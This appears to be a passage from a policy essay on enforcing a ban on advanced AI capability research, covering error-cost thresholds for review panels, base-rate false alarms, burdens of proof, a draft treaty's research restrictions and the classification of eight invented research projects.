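If *R* is 1, the enforcer clears projects with less than a 0.1 percent chance of falling under the ban, bans outright those with more than a 90 percent chance and reviews the rest. Suppose experts see a 5 percent chance that the hospital's training method would cut the cost of general-purpose models enough for the ban to cover it. The expected loss is 50 from clearing the method, 9.5 from banning it and 1 from reviewing it. Without a review tier, the enforcer would ban the method, whereas review gives the hospital group a 95 percent chance of being allowed to continue.

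Pauker and Kassirer derived a rule of this form for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). Under their rule, a doctor withholds treatment if a disease is unlikely enough, treats without testing if it is likely enough, and otherwise tests. The United States Government policy on pathogens has the same three outcomes, but its two probability thresholds don't come from any stated harms.

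The review tier protects lawful research most when a miss would be very harmful. If *M* rises from 1,000 to 1 million, an enforcer with no reviewers should ban any project with more than about a 0.001 percent chance of falling under the ban. An enforcer with accurate reviewers sends more projects to review but still bans only those above 90 percent, because that threshold, 1 − *R*/*F*, does not depend on *M*. People who fear a miss and people who fear wrongful bans therefore both have reason to fund more reviewers.

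The loss from a review, *R*, includes the delay to the researchers as well as the experts' fees. If a long wait raised *R* to 8, the enforcer should ban anything above 20 percent. Once *R* exceeds *FM*/(*F* + *M*), which is about 9.9 here, reviewing never gives the lowest expected loss. The tuberculosis laboratories whose grants NIH suspended in 2025 waited more than a year for a decision, so the review tier may have offered them little protection.

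### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real panels make mistakes. Suppose a panel catches 90 percent of covered projects and wrongly judges 5 percent of the others to be covered. The expected loss from sending a project to this panel is *R*, plus 0.1*pM* for the violations it misses and 0.05(1 − *p*)*F* for the lawful work it stops. With the same values of *R*, *M* and *F* as before, the enforcer should now clear a project if *p* is below about 0.17 percent and ban it without review if *p* is above about 7.8 percent.

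The threshold for an outright ban falls so far because the panel's approval is no longer reassuring enough. If a project has a 20 percent chance of being covered and the panel clears it, a chance of about 2.6 percent remains, still above the 1 percent at which the enforcer would rather ban than clear. The enforcer would ban the project whatever the panel concluded, so the review would be a waste of money. The National Academies give a medical example, an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98 percent if the result is abnormal and 76 percent if it is normal. Many doctors would skip that test because they would treat the patient either way.

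| Cost of a miss | Ban above, with no review | Ban above, with a perfect panel | Ban above, with the fallible panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 90% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 90% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 90% | 0.009% |

With a fallible panel, lawful research loses much of its protection as the harm assigned to a miss rises. If the enforcer sets its thresholds this way, researchers do better under a panel that misses fewer covered projects. With the harm of a miss held at 1,000, reducing the panel's miss rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the threshold for an outright ban from a 7.8 percent probability that a project is covered to about 44 percent.

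Reviewers can also count the same harm twice when a ban is based on expected effect. *The threshold model revisited* shows that the classic medical rule fails when the definition of a disease includes the outcomes that treatment is supposed to prevent, because doctors then count those outcomes in both the probabilities and the harms. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake with the condition about societal consequences in the US definition of DGOF research. They would do so if they raised *p* because an escaped virus would be terrible, and then multiplied it by an *M* based on a terrible escape. *M* should be the average harm from covered projects that go ahead, including the many that would hurt nobody.

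### Rare violations and false alarms

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose researchers propose 10,000 projects in a year and the ban covers 20 of them. A screen, perhaps an AI monitor that reads research plans, catches 95 percent of the covered projects and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. The panel, which can also make mistakes, then examines every flagged project.

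| Stage | Covered projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 9,980 |
| Flagged by the screen | 19 | about 299 |
| Banned by the panel | about 17 | about 15 |
| Cleared at either stage | about 3 | about 9,965 |

Only 19 of the 318 flagged projects, or 6 percent, are violations. The panel is much more accurate, but nearly half of its bans are still wrong. Lawful projects outnumber covered ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes, though neither the screen nor the panel is especially careless. If the ban covered 200 of the 10,000 projects, the same screen and panel would produce about 171 correct bans and 15 wrongful ones.

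Lawyers are often uneasy about using such base rates against an individual. Kaplow replies that when officials decide what people may do in future, ignoring base rates would be as strange as a doctor ignoring how common a disease is. He is right about base rates for kinds of project, but the unease makes more sense if the enforcer computes a rate for a kind of person, such as scientists from a particular country.

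At the invented costs, the screen and panel together lose about 3,370 units a year, not counting the cost of the screen, while banning everything the screen flagged would lose about 3,990. The totals are close, but the first policy stops 15 lawful projects and the second stops 299. The order would reverse if a miss counted as a loss of 1,400 units instead of 1,000. Banning every flagged project would then lose less, because the panel lets through about two violations that the screen had caught. An enforcer should therefore publish the expected numbers of misses and wrongful bans alongside any total, so that a legislature can see what it is choosing.

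These figures assume that the panel's errors are independent of the screen's, so that the panel is as accurate on flagged projects as on any others. This is unlikely. A harmless project that the screen flags probably resembles a dangerous one, and the panel may misjudge it for the same reason, especially if the panelists begin by reading the monitor's explanation. When a ban requires two adverse verdicts, shared errors mostly hurt lawful researchers. If the panel confirmed 20 percent of the false alarms instead of 5 percent, it would ban about 60 lawful projects along with the 17 it bans correctly. The panel might also catch more of the 19 real violations, since those that are easy for the screen to spot are probably easy for people too.

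Shared errors are more dangerous if the enforcer adds a second screen to catch what the first one misses. With about 20 covered projects a year, two independent screens that each catch 95 percent would both miss the same project about once in twenty years. Two monitors built on the same AI model might both miss one every year, while their agreement made everyone more confident.

### When a miss could mean extinction

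Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence research believe that a single miss could end human life. If an analyst values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, *M* becomes 8 trillion in units of $10,000. With a perfect panel, the enforcer would review virtually everything. Reviewing 10,000 projects would cost about $100 million, which a rich country could afford. With the fallible panel, the enforcer should ban any project with more than roughly a one in a hundred billion chance of being covered. No reviewer could show that the chance was that low for an ordinary chest-scan project, so nearly all research would stop.

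Kaplow's analysis supports this view, at least for ordinary dangers. He concludes that the required likelihood of harm would be "very low when acts posed great harm", and compares an ordinary driving test with one for people who will carry hazardous substances. But an enforcer that sets the harm of each miss at 8 trillion can clear hardly any research, while a driving examiner can still pass most careful drivers.

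A legislature could cap the weight an enforcer gives to missing a banned project by telling it to treat a miss as, say, 1,000 times as bad as a review. The legislature has already considered the risk of extinction in deciding how much research to ban. An enforcer that considers it again for each project overrides that decision and can justify stopping almost anything. People who take the risk seriously may object that the cap deliberately understates it, but if the legislature wants more protection, it can widen the ban or raise the cap in public.

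Another reply is to count only a project's marginal contribution, meaning how much allowing it would raise the chance of catastrophe. The hospital's method is several steps away from a superintelligent system, and another group might discover it within months. If allowing a covered project raised the chance of extinction by one in eight billion, the expected loss would be one life, or $10 million, which gives the original *M* of 1,000. If it raised the chance by one in a million, *M* would be 8 million. The reply is sound in principle, but nobody can estimate such small differences for a particular paper. It also fails when several laboratories are about to publish the same dangerous method. Each can truthfully argue that stopping it alone would achieve nothing, even though stopping all of them would prevent publication, so the enforcer should assess such projects together.

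The enforcer could also refuse to act on any probability below a fixed minimum, such as 0.1 percent. Reviewers can't reliably distinguish one chance in a million from one in a billion, and when *M* is enormous, such a guess can be enough to ban a project. But small probabilities add up: if 10,000 projects each had a 0.09 percent chance of being covered, an enforcer with this minimum would clear them all and could expect nine misses. A minimum is safer after a good screen, because the projects left unflagged are less likely to be covered. In the earlier example, unflagged projects have about a 0.01 percent chance of being covered, compared with 0.2 percent for the average proposal.

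All three replies leave *F* at 10, which may be a mistake. A ban that wrongly stopped work on controlling AI systems, or on vaccines for a pandemic virus, could also raise the risk of catastrophe. If both kinds of error could do extreme harm, the ratio between those harms may be moderate. A cap set by the legislature is still the most workable of the three replies, because the enforcer can apply it without estimating the probability of human extinction. Estimates of marginal contribution are more useful for setting the cap than for judging single projects.

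### How an uncertain ban changes what researchers do

The calculations so far treat the 10,000 projects as fixed, but researchers decide what to propose partly by guessing how the enforcer will react. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modeled people who must choose how far to go before they know where a court will set the limit. The chance of escaping punishment after going too far weakens their incentive to be careful. But being more careful also makes punishment less likely, which can reward them for more caution than society would want.

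Suppose a laboratory is deciding how far to scale up a risky experiment. At the best level for society, one more step would add 10 to the laboratory's benefit and 10 to the expected harm. The total expected harm at that level is 100, and there is a 30 percent chance that a court will make the laboratory pay for all of it. If one step back would lower that chance by 10 percentage points, the laboratory would give up a benefit of 10 but save about 13 in expected payments, so it would be too cautious. Of that 13, 3 comes from doing less harm and 10 from the lower chance of having to pay. If one step back lowered the chance by only 5 points, the laboratory would save about 8 and would not be cautious enough.

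In general, the laboratory is too cautious when:

*q*′*L* > (1 − *q*)*L*′

Here *L* is the total harm and *q* is the probability of punishment, while *L*′ and *q*′ are how much each rises with one more step. Calfee and Craswell found that people can be too cautious even if courts err equally often in each direction, so making a vague standard fair on average does not remove the problem.

Their model suggests reducing the penalty for slight violations. If offenders pay only for the harm beyond what the law allows, they no longer have an incentive to be too cautious, although some may still take too much risk. A research ban tends to punish slight violations heavily. A laboratory slightly over the line loses its whole project, and some violations of the American superintelligence bill would carry prison terms. Researchers will probably stay well away from such a line, especially because they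 have careers to protect, whereas the people in the model are indifferent to risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) adds that uncertainty hurts businesses when enforcement is more likely for larger deviations from the law. An enforcer that concentrates on the most suspicious projects would create those conditions.

There is little direct evidence on how much lawful research a ban deters. The closest large study concerns NIH's 2018 investigations of scientists with links to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* compared 35,140 lead researchers who had worked with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell relative to the second's. NIH can have investigated only a small fraction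 of the first group, so the decline suggests that enforcement affected many scientists who were not investigated. But worsening relations between the two countries may also have reduced output by ending useful collaborations, and NIH was investigating foreign ties rather than banning a subject.

American rules require laboratories to register before keeping "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues of how research on two of them, anthrax and Ebola, changed after the rules tightened in 2002. The number of papers on both rose because the government was spending much more on biodefense, but papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. They also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules. After allowing for that general decline, anthrax research produced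 about a quarter as many papers per dollar as before, and Ebola research about two-thirds as many. The study did not separate the cost of compliance from changes in the kind of research, and high-security laboratories are expensive to build whatever the rules require.

Neither case gives an enforcer a number to use, but both suggest that *F* should include an allowance for projects that scientists never propose, which a count of wrongful bans will miss. An enforcer could estimate that allowance by tracking publications in neighboring fields before and after the ban and comparing the change with that in a similar unregulated field.

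### Burdens of proof and the rule of lenity

Courts usually require a probability much higher than 1 percent. In American civil cases, the party bringing a claim must show that the claim is more likely than not to be right, and in criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The civil standard follows from the two-way formula if both errors are equally bad, because *F*/(*F* + *M*) is then one half. The old maxim that ten guilty people should go free before one innocent person suffers implies a threshold of about 91 percent.

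Kaplow explains why a regulator may reasonably use a different threshold from a court's. A trial mostly judges past conduct, and its verdict matters largely because the prospect of punishment influences what other people do. A licensing decision directly permits or prevents a future act, so the regulator should weigh that act's likely benefit and harm. Agencies already do this when they approve medicines or factory sites. Stopping a project on a 10 percent suspicion can therefore be defensible, even though imprisoning its leader on the same suspicion would be outrageous.

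But the formula assumes an honest enforcer. Kaplow thinks a very high standard of proof may be best where officials could use the law against political opponents, and the same concern applies to a company that has fallen out with the government. An enforcer that needs only a 1 percent suspicion to stop a project can find grounds to stop almost anybody's. Requiring it to state its evidence and its estimate of *p* before it bans anything would not prevent abuse, but a court could then check both.

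Under the *rule of lenity*, when a criminal law has two plausible readings, the court adopts the one that favors the defendant. The rule addresses doubt about what a law means, unlike burdens of proof, which address doubt about what happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025) gives the example of a 2008 case in which the "proceeds" of crime could mean either total receipts or profits. Four justices relied on lenity to choose profits, the narrower reading.

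Defendants can't always count on the rule of lenity. SCOTUSblog describes the rule as "in disarray", because some decisions apply it whenever reasonable doubt remains about a law's reach, while others require a "grievous ambiguity". *New Grounds for Lenity* (2025) argues that the US Supreme Court now gives regulated industries more benefit of the doubt than criminal defendants, since it reads agencies' powers narrowly on major questions but often reads criminal laws broadly. An agency that stretched a research ban to cover most AI work might therefore lose in court even if nobody faced prison.

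The Supreme Court also has other ways to narrow a criminal law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the US chemical weapons law to charge a woman who put caustic substances on things her husband's lover was likely to touch. The law's broad definition of a chemical weapon seemed to cover this. The court refused to turn a law about warfare and terrorism into a general law against poisoning, largely because the states normally deal with such assaults. The Congressional Research Service describes three cases in which the court struck down provisions that depended on a "substantial" or "serious potential" risk of violence. Those provisions made judges assess an imagined typical version of a crime, so the rulings do not invalidate every law that mentions substantial risk. But they are a warning to anyone who wants to turn the pathogen policy's wording into a criminal offense.

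Lenity limits the use of the error-cost formula. Suppose the only doubt about the hospital's method is whether halving the cost counts as a "dramatic" reduction, and reviewers see a 30 percent chance that a court would say it does. If the enforcer treats that 30 percent as *p*, it will ban the method outright, because 30 percent is far above 7.8 percent. It would do the same with every vague word in the law, since even a slim chance that a broad reading was correct would be enough. The enforcer would soon be applying a much wider ban than the legislature passed.

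So *p* should measure only doubt about the facts, given a settled reading of the law. While the enforcer waits for a ruling on a disputed reading, it may have to pause the project briefly. If the ruling is that the ban covers the hospital's method, the group should have to stop, but it should face no penalty for having relied on a plausible narrower reading.

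## Which AI research would count as banned capability work

An enforcer can keep legal doubts out of its estimates only if someone has settled what the law covers. Nobody has settled this for AI research, though the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 comes closest. Article VIII defines the research that governments would restrict, and Article IX describes how they would check compliance. The main target is *capability research*, which makes AI systems more capable in general or reduces the resources needed to reach a given capability.

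### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" and research that would undermine verification of the treaty. Scher and colleagues name four categories:

1. better ways to train general-purpose systems, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the computation needed;
2. ways to train across scattered computers that would let somebody develop ASI outside monitored facilities, or to get around the treaty's computing limits;
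3. advances in manufacturing AI chips;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities". The draft does not define that phrase or specify how much progress is "material" or "significant". The two chip categories have no such qualifier, so an engineer who makes an AI chip 1 percent more efficient has done restricted research unless "materially" also limits the four categories. A court could read the article either way.

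The draft defines ASI as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody can measure how far a slightly better training method moves the world towards that. The draft also words its exemption for applications in two ways. One paragraph exempts work that does not advance general capabilities "toward ASI levels", while the next permits work that does not advance them, without that qualification. A project that makes general models a little better, but nowhere near superintelligent, is exempt under the first wording but may not be under the second.

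A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor *Controlled* research and make it available for review. They would prevent *Banned* research, including funding, teaching or publishing it. The draft gives no criterion for separating the two classes, so researchers could know that the treaty restricts their project without knowing whether they have to report it or abandon it.

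The article's wording is narrower than its accompanying notes, according to which the ban must cover any work that could make training more efficient, however small the gain. An enforcer should follow the article, but a court deciding what "significantly" means might well consult the notes.

Article VIII also has no exemption for safety research. This is odd, because Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the treaty in force until researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The technical body could approve large training runs for safety evaluations, but that power comes from the article on training, not Article VIII. A safety researcher with a new training method would have to argue that it did not materially advance capabilities.

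### How governments would check

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to restricted research, penalizes violations, and gives people a secure way to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. Officials from the United States and China would also interview researchers who used to do restricted work or now do work close to it. They would track where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories.

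The argument that monitoring is feasible depends on the small number of people involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Each kind of monitoring has precedents. An international center founded in 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, and the US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant.

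Employment records can show that a researcher has left an AI company for a drug company, but not what she does there. An interview might reveal that, but the draft lets her home government oversee the interview, which protects her from mistreatment and also makes it harder for her to reveal a secret government project. An auditor in the office will learn the most, but will then have to decide whether the work is restricted, and none of these methods makes the definition clearer.

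Scher (2025) discussed an earlier version of the draft in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He called verification of the research ban one of the draft's weak points and described the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". He also warned that these methods depend on people doing the research. If AI systems did most of it, inspectors would have to find out what everybody was asking those systems to do.

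That problem has since become more immediate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that AI itself caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in research at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half. Even on the lower figure, a record of who works where would leave out the growing part of the research that AI does.

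### Safety methods that also made models more useful

The best-known case of overlap is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and the first model is then trained to score well on those predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) used this method to teach a simulated robot to backflip with about 900 human judgments. Part of the motivation was safety, since a person who writes down a goal for an AI system can easily leave out something important.

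OpenAI later used the method to train language models to follow instructions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, built with the same method, came out in November 2022 and set off a commercial race. The method added little to what the models knew, and scores on some standard tests fell slightly. Whether the method advanced "general cognitive capabilities" therefore depends on whether the phrase means what a model could do in principle or what people can get it to do.

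Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this overlap in the tests researchers use to measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, they combined ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score for dozens of models, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including a popular test of truthfulness, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. Others did not, and on a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

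A correlation across models does not show that any safety technique makes models more capable. A larger model may get a better safety score just because it knows more facts. The study is therefore weak support for banning safety research, but it does give the enforcer good reason to doubt applicants who cite a better safety score as proof that their work is exempt. Those applicants should also have to report any change in the model's general score.

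Models' general scores are now easier to compare because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical scale that works even if the models took different tests. An enforcer could use such a scale as a working definition of "general cognitive capabilities". But the score depends on which tests go into it, and developers can train for those tests. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

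### How large a gain is "significant"?

The enforcer could quantify "significantly" by converting a gain into months of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, the hospital's method, which halves the computation, equals about seven and a half months of progress.

A newer experiment suggests that progress is slower and comes from a different source. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models with combinations of published model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year. At that rate, halving the computation needed for training would equal about thirteen months of progress.

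These experiments were small, with at most 10^19 operations each. Patel and Han point out that data quality may matter less for large models, and that new designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Even so, an enforcer that watched only for clever algorithms could miss much of the progress. Article II of the draft counts the selection and generation of data among the methods used to create leading models, so a project to filter web pages better could be restricted research, though it may look routine.

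The normal rate of progress can also change. In November 2026 OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of its models since GPT-3.5, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. METR's analysis of 13 of these models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that the loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If an enforcer had decided in 2025 that a significant gain meant one year's normal improvement, OpenAI would now be making one about every seven weeks.

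We can't tell from the loss figures how much of this came from research, because more computation, better data and better algorithms all reduce the loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of stored-up research with computing power it hadn't been able to use. If so, the slow years were the unusual ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also mentions, but doubts, a concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement.

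Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of later training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the jump is hard to credit to any one change, because reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of one another.

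No current estimate supports a precise definition of a significant gain. An enforcer could still choose and publish a fixed figure, such as a 30 percent cut in computation at a stated scale. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would not change whenever the industry sped up.

### Eight projects

A reviewer can resolve much of the ambiguity by asking whether the result carries over to general-purpose models, how large the gain is, whether the method is already public, and whether a less general version could answer the same scientific question. The fourth question is the most useful because it lets the reviewer ask for a change to the project instead of forecasting its result.

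The projects below are invented, and each classification assumes a ban worded like Article VIII. "Needs review" covers work that would probably be classified as Controlled.

| Project | Carries over? | Likely gain | Already public? | Less general version | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find internal signs that a published model is lying | Some insights may | Usually small | The model and basic tools are | Study one behavior in one model | Outside the ban |
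| Test whether a model can do AI research | The test tasks could | None from testing; perhaps large from training on the tasks | No | Publish scores without the tasks | Outside the ban, but releasing the tasks needs review |
| Develop a new human-feedback method that teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests | Yes | Uncertain, possibly large | The basic method is | Train refusals and hold other abilities steady | Needs review |
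| Compress a general model by storing its numbers less precisely | Yes | Large for running models, small for training them | Largely | Compress a specialized model | Outside the ban |
| Develop a new way to train one model across distant sites | Yes | Large, because it weakens inspection | Earlier versions are | Use a published method on medical scans | Banned |
| Train a model to predict how proteins fold | Hardly | Small | Mostly | Already narrow | Outside the ban |
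| Train a general language model to prove theorems | Yes | Possibly large | Partly | Build a prover that knows only formal logic | Banned |
| Write a theory paper on learning from less data | If it yields a method | Unknown | No | Prove limits without describing a method | Needs review |

**Interpretability.** The first project belongs to *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a trained model. The enforcer should clear it because it examines a finished model without improving it, and should ask for a separate application if the team later wants to redesign training. The best argument for restricting the project is that people who understand a system can build a better one. For example, the designers of H3, a 2022 alternative to the transformer, used simple copying and recall tasks that came partly from interpretability research to find weaknesses in earlier designs. But if such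 an indirect contribution counted as a material advance, the ban would cover most of the science of AI, including the knowledge that the treaty is meant to give researchers time to gain.

**Dangerous-capability evaluation.** Testing a model does not make it more capable, and a ban's enforcer needs the results. Some evidence suggests that evaluations can still aid capability work, though. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". A set of difficult tasks with automatic scoring is also good material for reinforcement learning. These are reasons to control what evaluators release, but not to stop the tests.

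**Human-feedback training.** An enforcer could reasonably ban the third project. A method that helps a chatbot learn refusals from a few human judgments might also help it learn programming from a few examples, and the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 suggests how much later training can add. Another enforcer could just as reasonably clear it, because refusing to help with a bioweapon is a clear safety benefit and the basic technique has been public since 2017. To narrow this disagreement, the team could try the method on a small, existing model and measure its scores on unrelated tasks before and after. If the model refuses more and its other scores don't improve, the project should go ahead.

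**Model compression.** Suppose a general model stores each of its 120 billion parameters in 16 bits, for a total of 240 gigabytes. If engineers cut each parameter to 4 bits, the model takes up 60 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single H100 chip. Article VIII's first category concerns the computation needed to *develop* a system, but this project reduces the memory needed to run one.

There is a serious case against clearing a paper on rounding a model's numbers so that it takes less computation to run. The notes to Article VIII list inference, the running of a finished model, among the areas where algorithms must not be improved. A model that takes less computation to run can also make more practice attempts during reinforcement learning on the same chips. And Scher and colleagues let people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute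 much to building ASI. If that is no longer true, putting a capable model on one chip makes inspection much harder. Even so, rounding is a routine technique, and banning one more paper on it would achieve little. A new method of *distillation*, however, needs review. Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, which can cut the computation needed to develop a capable system.

**Training across scattered sites.** Hospitals in several countries might want to work together over ordinary internet connections to train a model that reads medical scans, without pooling patients' records. But one proposed verification system relies on slow connections. Inspectors could let groups of chips run existing models but limit communication between the groups, so that nobody could combine them for a large training run. Scher wondered in his talk whether this would still work if distributed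 training methods improved.

The hospitals can reply that the method is already public. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, which matched ordinary training in their tests while communicating 500 times less. But they tested it on small language models, and verification would be threatened if someone got such a method to work on the largest ones. Article VIII covers a method that would let somebody develop ASI out of inspectors' sight, even if it doesn't produce a more capable model. The enforcer should ban the search for a better general method and let the hospitals use the published one on their scans.

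**A protein model.** Research on a model that predicts protein shapes would be lawful, because the model can't write software or plan a project, and the draft treaty expressly encourages drug discovery. Protein models share parts of their design with chatbots, so a new training technique developed for one could spread to the other. That would justify reviewing the technique but not the whole project. The treaty's limit on training may cause the researchers more trouble. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.07×10^24 operations to train, slightly more than the draft allows without an exception, so training a similar model would need special permission. If the model could help somebody design a toxin, a different enforcer would handle that risk.

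A team plans to build a **general mathematics agent** by starting with a general language model and rewarding it for correct proofs. The strongest reason to clear the project is that Article VIII lists scientific discovery as a permitted application, and mathematicians would say that proving theorems is as specific as reading scans. But the training method is close to how developers improved reasoning in general. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on programming tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, so the skills may not carry over everywhere. A ban aimed at general capability should probably still cover this project, because the team is training general reasoning.

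The same mathematicians have two narrower options. They could train a specialist model from scratch on formal proofs, which a computer can check, and submit that plan for review. Or they could write software that prompts an existing model for proof ideas and checks them, without changing the model. The draft's definition of methods used to create leading models excludes prompting, so the second plan is probably legal, despite the notes' comments on inference.

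**A theory paper on data efficiency.** People learn language from far less text than AI models need. Scher and colleagues take this as a sign that much more efficient algorithms exist. A mathematician might find one using only a whiteboard, and chip monitoring would not detect the work. If the paper described a working method, anyone with a small cluster could use it, and the enforcer would have no later chance to intervene.

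Most theory papers never improve any model, and banning one outright would suppress an idea before anyone knew whether it was useful. A reviewer can check whether the paper only proves the minimum amount of data any learner needs or also describes a procedure that reaches that limit. The enforcer should clear a paper that only proves a limit at once. If the paper also describes a general procedure, the enforcer should keep it unpublished while the procedure is tested on a small model, and give the authors an answer within weeks.

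### Other ways to draw the line

The difficulty of these cases has led people to propose simpler bans. Banning only large training runs would allow research on all eight questions, though the protein team would still need permission for a run the size of ESM3's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed this approach two years before MIRI's draft. The enforcer of such a cap would count computing operations and would not need to review theory papers.

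The main objection is that research would gradually make the cap ineffective. At the rate of progress that Patel and Han's results imply, it would take more than seven years before a training run could match one that uses a hundred times as much computation today, compared with about four years if efficiency tripled each year. A cap on training might also slow the research, because some innovations help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. Researchers who could run only the smaller experiment might discard it. People who expect a ban to last only a few years could therefore reasonably leave research unrestricted, provided that AI doesn't greatly speed up the search for better methods.

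OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits on pretraining loss instead. Companies would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. The limits would account for better algorithms as well as more computation. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but objects that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that companies under such a limit would have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and could use the time before crossing it to find better ways to train. Mowshowitz adds that loss scores from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the data and on how each model divides text into pieces.

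Tadepalli prefers to restrict the computing power used for research. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work done by AI. Halving the computing power available for experiments while labor stayed the same would slow progress by about 27 percent, and a 90 percent cut would slow it by about 65 percent. A compute limit has an advantage over Article VIII because inspectors would not have to judge ideas. But it would slow harmless and dangerous projects alike, and small experiments would continue. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, 36 people had set 77 records by March 2026. Many of their tricks may not work on large models, though a few probably do.

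*Banning by intent* would prohibit anyone from pursuing superintelligence or paying others to, and would leave most of the eight teams alone. It would probably deter more people than it could convict, because researchers generally want to publish, keep their jobs and stay within the law. Like other purpose tests, it would work best against organizations that mainly pursue the forbidden goal. But neither the hospitals that want to train together nor the theorist intends to build superintelligence, and their methods would work just as well for someone who did. Banning by intent would therefore be useful alongside a cap on training, but it would be a poor way to control methods.

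A government could instead *ban a broad field and license exceptions*. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did something similar for nuclear weapons, restricting all data about them from the moment of creation unless a commission released it. In machine learning, this would remove most arguments about whether a gain is significant, because everything in the field would need a licence. If each of the 70,000 people who attend the top conferences proposed one project a year, and each review took $10,000 of expert time, reviews would cost $700 million a year. A government could afford that, but the bigger problem would be the queue, which would delay tens of thousands of harmless projects. People working on new medical models would probably give up before people with company lawyers.

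Finally, some people would *restrict no research at all*. They argue, among other things, that no workable line exists. The eight cases only partly support this. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about human feedback, compression and the theory paper, but few would struggle with the protein model, and Article VIII explicitly mentions scattered training. A ban can work despite a gray zone if the zone is small compared with the research that reviewers can sort quickly. Nobody knows how small it would be, but independent reviewers could find out inexpensively by classifying a few hundred recent papers as a trial.

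They also argue that governments should not forbid inquiry, even where they can define what they forbid. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary to prevent ASI. In the United States, the objection may also have legal force. Scher noted in his talk that courts have never settled whether the government may restrict nuclear ideas from the moment someone conceives them. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

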